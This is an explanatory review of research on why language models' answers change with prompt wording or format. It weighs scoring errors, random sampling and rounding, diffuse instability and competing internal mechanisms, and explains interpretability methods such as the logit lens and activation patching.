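# Prompt sensitivity in language models: competing internal mechanisms or noise

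## What prompt sensitivity is, and what noise and competition would mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model extends it piece by piece. If the prompt contains a question, the extension usually contains an answer, which can depend on how the user asks the question. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with about eight billion parameters, for the antonyms of the same set of words, changing only the prompt around each word. Accuracy differed between prompts by up to a factor of four.

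Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that identifiable parts of the network promote different answers, and that the phrasing of the prompt shifts the balance between them. Others attribute the effect to many small disturbances throughout the network, not to identifiable parts. Still others think that much of it comes from how evaluators sample and score the answers, and that the model itself is fairly steady. People use the word "noise" for almost anything other than competition between parts, so its meanings need to be separated before these explanations can be compared.

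### What changes, and how to count it

Most evaluations put each question into a template, which is the fixed wording, layout and labels around it. A format change alters the layout or labels but not the words, for example by adding a space or by numbering the answer options instead of lettering them. A wording change substitutes synonyms or a full paraphrase. An order change rearranges the same material, such as the premises of an argument or the solved examples (also called demonstrations) that a few-shot prompt uses to show the model a task.

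Actual comparisons are rarely this clean. In the antonym test, some prompts described the task in words, while others demonstrated it with varying numbers of examples. More examples give the model more information, so part of that fourfold gap may fall outside a strict definition of prompt sensitivity. Paraphrases raise the same problem to a lesser degree, since two wordings rarely mean exactly the same thing.

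Researchers also measure sensitivity at different levels. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, report the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across 12 templates. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use individual answers to measure sensitivity for each input. They count how many times, f, the most common answer appears among n + 1 versions of the input and compute s = 1 − f/(n + 1). If 9 of 12 versions yield the same answer, s is 0.25. Lu and colleagues alter the question itself, sometimes in ways that may change its meaning, but the formula works just as well for templates. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the log probability of the correct next token under two prompts.

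These measures can disagree. Suppose a model gets the first 50 of 100 questions right under one template and the other 50 right under another. Accuracy is 50% both times, so its standard deviation across the two templates is zero, even though every answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Log probabilities can also shift a lot without any answer changing.

### How a transformer produces an answer

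The models in this literature are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two prompts that look alike to a person may differ a lot at this stage, because a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the original vector and the layer outputs so far, at each position, the residual stream.

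Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It weights each token up to and including the current one, mixes their vectors in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the residual stream at the current position. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and their outputs are summed. A feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a memory in which patterns in the incoming vector trigger stored vectors.

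After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats the process.

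The computation at each token can use only that token and the ones before it. In a few-shot prompt, the vectors for the first example therefore contain nothing about the later examples, while those for the last example can draw on all of them. Swapping these two examples changes the vectors from the first example onwards. A standard transformer cannot take in a set of premises without regard to their order, so reordering them should have some internal effect, though it may not change the answer.

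### Looking inside, and intervening

The logit lens decodes a vector from the middle of the network as though it were the last one. *MicroLens* (2026) defines it as applying the model's own final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate vector to get vocabulary words. Researchers can do much the same with the output of a single component, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) calls direct logit attribution. Yang and colleagues used this method to find attention heads whose output decodes to words for the task, such as "opposite", which they call lexical task heads. A known flaw of the lens is that its simplest form skips the normalisation that rescales the residual stream just before the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared its lens results with those of a method that avoids this flaw and found that they differed only in magnitude.

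Decoding a vector does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene in the model's computation. In ablation, they switch a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure whether and how the answer changes. This method is imprecise because a component may matter for several reasons (the language of the prompt, the topic, the grammar), and ablation removes them all together.

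Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activity with the saved activity. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The method misses components that treat both prompts alike. This is a limitation in general, but it suits the study of prompt sensitivity, because patching between two templates that hold the same question picks out the components that respond to the template.

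The direction of patching also matters. Patching activity from a successful run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, some models contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one, which can make an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

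### Five things people call noise

Random sampling is the most familiar source of noise. When the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs, and a researcher who runs each prompt only once cannot tell this variation from an effect of the prompt. The size of the problem depends on the measure. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) splits the variance of model outputs by source. For originality, prompts account for about 36% of the variance and repeated runs of the same model for about 11%. For fluency, the figures are about 4% and 34%.

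Even greedy decoding leaves some run-to-run variation in practice, because computers round numbers and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding under 12 hardware set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together). In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across set-ups. In a 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was about 2 points. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation that ordinary users see to batch size, which changes with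 server load; given exactly the same batch, the computation repeats bit for bit. Rounding can change the answer only where the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, as in one example from Yuan and colleagues where their probabilities were 46.65% and 46.64%.

Having too few test questions also creates noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness and get 50 and 52 right. The standard deviation of such a score is about 5 questions, so the gap of 2 is no evidence that one model is better. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two prompt templates. But this noise only makes it uncertain which template would do better on new questions, not whether an answer changed between templates, even on a small test.

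Scoring errors are a fourth kind. A scorer may reject a correct answer because of its form, and Hua and colleagues attribute much of the sensitivity reported in the literature to such errors.

The remaining possibility is diffuse instability, in which sensitivity arises from many small changes across the network rather than from a small set of components. It need not be random. A hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, always gives the same output for the same input, but gives a completely different output if one character changes. A language model run deterministically can be highly sensitive in the same way. Lu and colleagues found that greedy decoding lowered sensitivity compared with random sampling but that plenty remained, so sampling increases sensitivity but isn't its only source. They also infer that the sensitive cases are those where the rival labels have similar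 probabilities.

The statistical use of "noise" blurs the distinction further. Wang counts prompt formatting as a source of "prediction noise", along with random seeds. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as random draws whose contribution shrinks as an evaluator averages over more of them, whereas the effect of a scoring method does not shrink until the evaluator tries other scoring methods. Both are sensible ways to run an evaluation, but they don't show what causes prompt sensitivity, because an evaluator can treat templates as random even if each one affects the model through a definite and discoverable mechanism.

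### Why rival answers always compete

Take two candidate answers, A and B. The logit margin is the logit of A minus the logit of B. If it is positive, A wins under greedy decoding; if it is negative, B wins. The ratio of their probabilities is e raised to the power of the margin. Since the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the step from there to the logits is a matrix multiplication, Ferrando and colleagues show that the logits are themselves a sum with one term per component. The same then holds for the margin:

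m = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here cᵢ is component i's contribution to A's logit minus B's. It equals the dot product of the component's output vector and the difference between the output-matrix columns for A and B. The equation is exact only if we hold the final rescaling of the residual stream constant, because that rescaling depends on all the components.

Suppose the question asks for the opposite of "hot", and the two leading candidates are "cold" and "warm". The numbers below are invented for illustration.

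| Contribution to the margin of "cold" over "warm" | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head that carries the task ("opposite") | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| Head that favours words associated with "hot" | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Everything else | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Logit margin | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Under the first template, "cold" has about 57% of the two words' combined probability. Under the second it has about 45%, so a greedy model answers "warm". Only one contribution changed, and it fell by less than a third. If the margin had started at +5, the same fall would have made no visible difference. So the answer flips only if the margin starts small or the shift is large.

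In a second case, the head for the task stays at +1.6, but a hundred other components each lose 0.005. The margin again drops by 0.5 and the answer again flips. The two cases look identical from outside, and in both, some contributions favour "cold" while others favour "warm". Because logits are sums, this would be true of practically any network, even one with no organised parts, so the claim that rival answers compete at the output gives almost no information.

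Competition is a substantive claim if a few stable components produce it. From here on, mechanism competition means that two or more identifiable components or circuits push towards different answers to the same prompt. A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on a task. The phrase "mechanism competition" goes back to *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), a study of how models handle statements that contradict known facts. Components are identifiable only if they keep doing the same job when the question and the wording change. Listing the largest terms in the sum for one prompt is not enough, since every sum has largest terms.

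Transformers can develop separate mechanisms of this sort. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. One cue required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. However, the researchers designed the task to produce this separation, and there is no guarantee that an ordinary change of template involves separate mechanisms.

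The sum is also limited because it records only direct contributions to the output. In the invented example, the head that carries the task might have weakened because an unfamiliar layout disrupted an earlier component, which then passed the head a poorer signal. The sum would show the change in the head's contribution to the margin but not its earlier cause, which is one reason researchers use ablation and patching after reading off the terms.

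### What each view predicts

The accounts do make different predictions, at least when each stands alone.

| | Scoring and sampling | Diffuse instability | Mechanism competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Sampling errors scatter and average out; scoring errors fall on answers in an unexpected form | Errors go to whichever rival was already close, with no common theme | Errors lean towards the answer that one particular rival process supports |
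| Components involved | None in particular; the model may favour the same answer throughout | Very many, each with a small share | A few, which carry most of the change in the margin |
| Roles on new prompts | No prediction | The components that matter most vary from prompt to prompt | The same components keep pushing the same way |
| Effect of intervention | More samples or a better scorer removes the variation, with no change inside the model | Altering a few chosen components does little more than altering random ones | Strengthening or weakening a few components moves the answer in a predictable direction |

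A model may well fit each of the three columns on different questions, so the useful result is the share of questions that fits each column.

The row on stable roles is harder to test than it looks. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for a task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The circuits for individual prompts fell into clusters, and the attention heads received systematically different signals from one cluster to another, so a head can stay in the circuit while its role changes. Conversely, Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that two circuits with different components may carry out the same computation, so a change in components is not by itself evidence against a stable mechanism.

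Interventions can distinguish noise from competition only if they are narrow. Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts (their residual stream vectors at a chosen layer) to coincide, and sensitivity fell. Both diffuse instability and mechanism competition predict this, because the vectors include whatever a few components had written by that layer. Changing only a handful of heads is a better test, but near-ties make even those results hard to interpret. With a margin of +0.3, any disturbance larger than 0.3 in the right direction flips the answer, whatever component it comes from. Repaired answers are evidence for competition only if equally large changes to randomly chosen components repair fewer answers, and if the researchers picked their components on one set of prompts and tested them on another.

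## The view that scoring and random sampling produce much of the variation

### The format studies

Much of the evidence for prompt sensitivity comes from changes to formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates many layouts for one prompt. It varies the separator after field labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" (a colon, a dash, a line break), the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of the labels and the style of numbering, but not the words. For 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers kept the solved examples and their order fixed and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of 10 random layouts.

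The median gap was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, but one gap on Llama-2-13B reached 76 points. Large gaps remained with bigger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (extra training on following requests). In one task with four possible labels, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would get about 25% if the labels are equally common, so 4% suggests the model consistently preferred wrong labels.

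Sclar and colleagues also tested whether a layout's accuracy can be predicted from that of similar layouts. They built chains of three layouts, each one small change away from the last, and counted how often accuracy rose twice or fell twice. Three unrelated numbers do this a third of the time, because two of their six possible orders run steadily up or down. If each change raised or lowered accuracy independently of the other, the rate would be a half. The observed rates were 32.4% on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, so they found no sign that good layouts tend to be similar to other good layouts. Some of this disorder may come from the size of the test. Each accuracy was measured on 250 questions, which can obscure differences of two or three points, and about three-quarters of single changes moved accuracy by less than five points.

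Some features did affect accuracy on their own. When Sclar and colleagues ran 500 layouts per task on Llama-2-7B, different separators after the label gave clearly different ranges of accuracy on 22% of tasks by a strict criterion, while differences in capitalisation did so on none. The effect of a layout isn't random, though it may be hard to predict. A classifier given a compressed version of the model's last hidden state, 100 numbers per prompt, identified which of ten layouts the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on every task.

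Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024), in *Mind Your Format*, ran 21 models on four text-classification datasets. Their templates combine a wording for the input, a wording for the label and two separators, which makes 216 templates for the film-review dataset and 168 for each of the other three. Even for the largest models, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 35% of the mean. The solved examples also varied between these runs, so the template does not account for all of this variation. They then compared the ten best of 30 templates for each pair of models. Two models with unrelated preferences would share three or four templates by chance, and only a few pairs shared seven or more. Similarly, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which trains models on varied templates, reports that different models share the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

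### Measurements on newer models

Most of those models are now several generations old. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, split words, stray quotation marks, added personas and paraphrases. A judge model and three human annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

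The worst change to spelling or spacing lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The largest average loss was 21.6 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with stray characters around the prompt. Each figure is for the most harmful change in its group, so a typical change lowers scores less. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

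Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets question i right. Then

total variance = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The last term is zero if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. It made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. A share of about half is possible even when the results on most questions never change. Suppose a model always gets 90% of the questions right and gets each of the others right with half of the prompt versions. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The unstable questions contribute 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is 53% of the total. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their figure also includes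 any run-to-run noise, and they present it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

In other recent measurements, scores varied less with the prompt. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The three prompts were a plain question, one with an expert role and a method, and one that required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% with these prompts. Statistical tests showed that scores were equivalent across prompts to within 2 points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The tests could not show this for two small models that scored around 60%, although those models' scores did not differ significantly either.

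GPT-5 got only about 12 questions wrong, and a score that high leaves little room for sensitivity. Reasoning may also reduce sensitivity, and Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But when they had Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from three kinds of damage to the text fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### How scoring turns right answers into wrong ones

To find out how much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring, Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark and greedy decoding. They scored the replies both by the usual rules and with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

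On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the usual rules and 0.005 with the judge. The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order.

The usual rule for multiple-choice tests is likelihood scoring, in which the model never writes an answer. The evaluator reads off how probable the model makes each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's choice. This works well if the next piece of text would have been an option. But one of the 12 templates asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all its probability on "I". Suppose "A" gets 0.02% and "C" gets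 0.03%. The scorer records C, even if the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option A". (The percentages are invented.)

Some evaluators score each answer option by the likelihood of its full text, so the phrasing of the options affects the result. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) replaced each option with its most probable paraphrase. In one English test of a small model, this raised the average log-likelihood of correct options by 1.50 and of wrong ones by 1.79, which multiplies their probabilities by roughly 4.5 and 6. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points. In a Spanish test, the correct options gained slightly more than the wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 4 points. Rewording thus changes every option's score a lot, and a small difference between the gains of correct and wrong options can raise or lower accuracy.

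Rigid answer matching, the other common rule, scores the text of the reply but accepts only certain forms of the answer. The standard score on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, counts overlapping words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

The comparison on ARC-Challenge is weak because likelihood scoring uses the model's probabilities and the judge's score is based on its text, so the two measure different behaviour. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) isolated the scorer's effect by marking the same replies in different ways. Their default scorer took the first character of a reply as the chosen letter. When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, replies began with words such as "Let" or "First", and the mean accuracy of five small models on ARC-Challenge was 14%, compared with 80% under four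 other prompts. Accuracy rose to 76% when they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", and to 81% when they instead added "Final answer:" to each reply and had the model supply one letter, which shows that nearly all of the drop was a scoring error.

Good rules can score answers as well as a judge can. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used rules that recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with or without the judge. The effect also appears in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which using the judge cut the standard deviation across templates from 14 points to 2.

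The choice of scorer affected the older results of Sclar and colleagues, who used both exact matching and likelihood scoring. Under exact matching, 24% of single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under likelihood scoring. The scorer can even change which layout looks better. In one task, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under likelihood scoring, but in their example for exact matching, the layout with colons did better, by 61% to 33%. Their prompts contained solved examples, which show the model what form the answer should take, so the mismatch between reply and scorer should have been smaller than in tests without examples. Scoring is therefore unlikely to explain all of their results, but the 76-point gap does not measure how much a user's answers would change.

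Unreadable replies are harder to classify because they may contain the right answer in an unexpected form, which is a scoring error, or no answer, which is a failure of the model. In the exact-matching tests by Sclar and colleagues, accuracy correlated with the share of replies that matched any valid option, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.96. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found a similar pattern in 140,000 replies from four models, where much of the difference in accuracy between formats was associated with whether a program could extract an answer. These correlations alone do not distinguish scoring errors from model failures.

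Scoring errors can also begin with a real change inside the model. In the "I have chosen option" example, the template did change the probabilities of "A" and "C". That wouldn't matter to a user who reads the full reply, but it might matter to a researcher who studies the model's internals, because the logit margin between two labels has the same flaw as likelihood scoring. If the template leads the model to begin with some other word, the margin at that position may be only weakly related to the answer that follows.

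### Questions that change while the average stays still

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines two flip rates, the share of right answers that become wrong under paraphrase and the share of wrong answers that become right, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

The human check by Hua and colleagues shows how much an average can hide. Three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. Correctness was identical across all the templates for 73% of questions overall. The three multiple-choice benchmarks, where the replies came from Gemma-2, differed widely:

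| Benchmark | Rank correlation of four open models, likelihood scoring | Rank correlation of the same models, judge | Questions with identical correctness across 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

On ARC-Challenge, the model whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points changed between right and wrong on 14% of the sampled questions. These figures are compatible if the changes go in both directions and mostly cancel. The benchmark's test set has 1,172 questions, and 14% of that is about 164. If each of these questions were an independent coin toss under every template, the standard deviation of accuracy would be √(164 × 0.25)/1172, or about 0.5 percentage points. Most unstable questions are probably less evenly balanced than a coin toss, which would make the figure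 somewhat smaller. The small standard deviation does count against the idea that a template pushes most questions the same way.

The measure of identical correctness is strict because it counts a question as unstable if even one result among 12 differs from the rest, but it misses changes from one wrong answer to another. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted distinct answers and found that, on average across models, 15% to 30% of questions received two or more answers when paraphrased.

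The scoring explanation is weakest on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Almost half of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong, and even with a judge the rank correlation of the four open models was only 0.50. The correlation rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, probably because they beat the small open models under almost any template. The higher figure is therefore little help to someone choosing between models of similar strength.

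The same pattern appears in newer models. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two equivalent wordings and found similar accuracy on both. But for DeepSeek-V3.2, gpt-5.1 and gemini-3-flash-preview-thinking, the share of problems solved under both wordings was clearly lower than the accuracy on either one. This gap was smaller for the strongest models. Two runs of the same wording would also sometimes disagree, so rewording may not explain the whole gap.

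The scoring view therefore explains variation in average accuracy much better than it explains changes in answers to individual questions. It accounts for most of the variation in ARC-Challenge accuracy across templates, but human markers still found that many of the model's answers changed.

### Judges are also sensitive to prompts

A judge is a language model that reads a prompt, so replacing a fixed rule with a judge could bring prompt sensitivity back in. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items that already had human labels. Each judge saw an item under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and saw each instruction twice. The researchers calculated

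Δ = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical repeats

A negative Δ means that rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does. The average was −0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, −0.045 for choosing the better of two responses, −0.057 (about 6 extra changes per 100 items) for judging whether a statement is true, and −0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Judges from one company are likely to share weaknesses, and once the researchers allowed for this, only the results for truth and coherence clearly exceeded 0.02 in size, the smallest effect they consider important in practice. A five-point scale also gives a verdict more ways to change, and when the researchers reduced the coherence ratings to high and low, the effect shrank to −0.074.

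Even this kind of test can create false sensitivity. In an earlier version, since withdrawn, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement for every judge.

The judge in the study by Hua and colleagues had an easier task because it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, its decisions agreed almost perfectly with the students', and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the results. Agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA, where answers are free text. Neither check involved rewording the judge's own instruction. Judge sensitivity is therefore a serious concern for ratings of quality but a minor one for multiple-choice questions with a known answer.

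### Random draws and rounding

The other source of variation in this view is random sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the samples are. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before computing probabilities. If the leading answer has a logit margin of m over a rival, the odds in its favour are e^(m/T). Lower temperatures therefore favour the leader more strongly, and T = 0 conventionally means greedy decoding.

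With a margin of 0.3, as in the invented example of "cold" and "warm", the leading answer is drawn 57% of the time at T = 1, and two runs of the same prompt disagree 49% of the time. At T = 0.1, it is drawn 95% of the time and two runs disagree 9% of the time. With a margin of 5, two runs at T = 1 disagree only 1.3% of the time. A researcher who samples once from each of two templates at T = 1 would therefore see the answer change on nearly half of the questions with a margin of 0.3, even if the template had no effect.

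The effect of random sampling depends on the task. Repeated runs varied a lot in fluency on the creative tasks mentioned earlier. But on the law-school test, Ku sampled five answers per question and took the most common one, which had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

Greedy decoding removes the random draws but leaves rounding errors, which depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three significant digits would compute 1000 + 4 + 4 as 1000 if it added from the left, because each 4 would be lost in rounding. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1010. Batch size can change the result because a graphics processor splits long sums differently when it handles more prompts together. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two to three significant decimal digits. If a model stores its logits in this format, values near 20 can differ only in steps of 0.125, and a margin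 of 0.1 between two tokens may vanish or change sign.

Rounding differences matter more in long answers, because if one changes a word early in a chain of reasoning, everything after it builds on the new word. This probably explains why the reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested varied so much more between hardware set-ups than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did. Gemma-2's 28-point deviation across templates on ARC-Challenge is probably too large to come from rounding. The half-point deviation that remained when a judge scored the answers is smaller than the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues measured, although they used different models and tests.

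Identical prompts can get different answers even at a temperature of zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues used that setting for 24 of their 25 judges and repeated the same prompts. Across 98 combinations of judge and task, agreement between repeats ranged from 63% to 100%, and it was at least 99% in a third of the combinations. Rounding may cause some of the disagreement, and a provider's software may also fail to apply the setting.

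The way a user accesses the model also affects how much its answers vary. When the researchers called Claude Haiku 4.5 directly, it gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt 99.8% of the time. The figure fell to 68% when they used an agent program that sends items fifty at a time and doesn't let users set the temperature.

### What repeated runs can and cannot rule out

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes repeatability, which an evaluator tests by running the same prompt again, from robustness, which requires changing the prompt or the settings. A comparison of templates needs to test both. In the coherence task of Bellibatlu and colleagues, two judges gave matching ratings under two wordings at similar rates, 62.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 66.8% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. When the prompts were identical, the DeepSeek judge's ratings matched only 63.0% of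 the time, while the Llama judge's always matched. Wording therefore explains all of the Llama judge's changes, but the test cannot detect an effect of wording on the DeepSeek judge amid the random variation in its ratings.

Subtracting the noise does not fully solve the problem. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities that a judge gives answer k under each of the two wordings. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σpₖqₖ, and two runs with the same wording agree with probability Σpₖ² or Σqₖ². If we average those last two and subtract them from the first, we get

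Δ = −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

If a judge always answers yes under one wording and always answers no under the other, Δ is −1. If it answers yes 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other, its most common answer still changes, but Δ is only −0.04. Because noise can bring Δ close to zero in this way, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results where agreement between repeats is below 90%.

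The number of repeats also matters. If ten independent runs of a prompt all give the same answer, the true chance of a different answer could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty matching runs lower that limit to about 10%. Greedy decoding on the same machine with the same batch will give the same answer every time, even when two answers are nearly tied, so even a thousand matching runs don't show how large the margin is. A better test would vary the batch size or hardware, or sample at a temperature above zero and record how often each answer appears.

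Repeated runs cannot detect scoring errors, because a scorer that rejects a correct answer for its form will reject it every time. They also cannot show that two templates mean the same thing. If two templates each give a consistent answer across varied runs, and those answers differ, chance is not a plausible explanation, and a person can check the scorer by reading the replies. The difference could still come from diffuse instability or from mechanism competition, and more repetition will not tell them apart because both can produce the same answers on every run.

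## The view that instability is spread through the whole model

Two studies look inside the model for the cause of prompt sensitivity, but neither names components that push towards rival answers. Liu and Chu measure how far apart equivalent prompts end up in the residual stream. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how changing the template alters the way a question's words combine to support an answer.

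Liu and Chu argue that models do not learn to group prompts with the same meaning, so training fits each wording separately and to a different degree. Qin and colleagues, who use greedy decoding throughout, attribute the sensitivity to unstable patterns of inference. Neither study calls the sensitivity random. Both explanations describe the network as a whole, so they fit the view that instability is spread through the model, but neither rules out that a few components cause the effects.

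### A bound on how far the probability can move

Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer. Let π(y | h) be the probability that the rest of the network gives to the next token y when it starts from h. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, y is the letter of the correct option. They want to explain

Δ log π = log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)

This is 0 if both prompts give y the same probability, and about 0.69 if the second prompt doubles it.

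The derivation treats the rest of the network as a smooth function and approximates it by its slope at h₀. That slope is the gradient, ∇ log π, a list of numbers that give the rate at which log π changes as each coordinate of h increases. With Δh = h₁ − h₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is

Δ log π = ∇ log π · Δh + remainder

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The remainder shrinks roughly with the square of ‖Δh‖, the length of the difference vector, so Liu and Chu drop it on the grounds that prompts with the same meaning should lie close together. A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and a cosine is never larger than 1 in size. This gives the Cauchy–Schwarz bound:

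|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖

So the probability can change only slightly if the output depends weakly on h, or if the two prompts end up close together. Liu and Chu expected the second condition to hold in a good network because they had seen something similar in an image classifier, where pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages.

They then tested 11 language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks into 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank with depth, but too little to offset this growth, and the bound tended to rise across layers in every model. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart and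 therefore cannot keep their probabilities equal.

In most comparisons, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. This order roughly matches the accuracy losses that Romanou and colleagues measured in commercial models.

Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure based on the share of template pairs in which one template leads to a correct answer and the other to a wrong one. If 9 of 12 templates lead to a correct answer on a question, 27 of the 66 pairs differ, and the question scores 0.41. The average bound rose with this score within each model family. This is some evidence that the bound tracks real behaviour, but each family contains only two or three models.

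### Why a large bound is weak evidence

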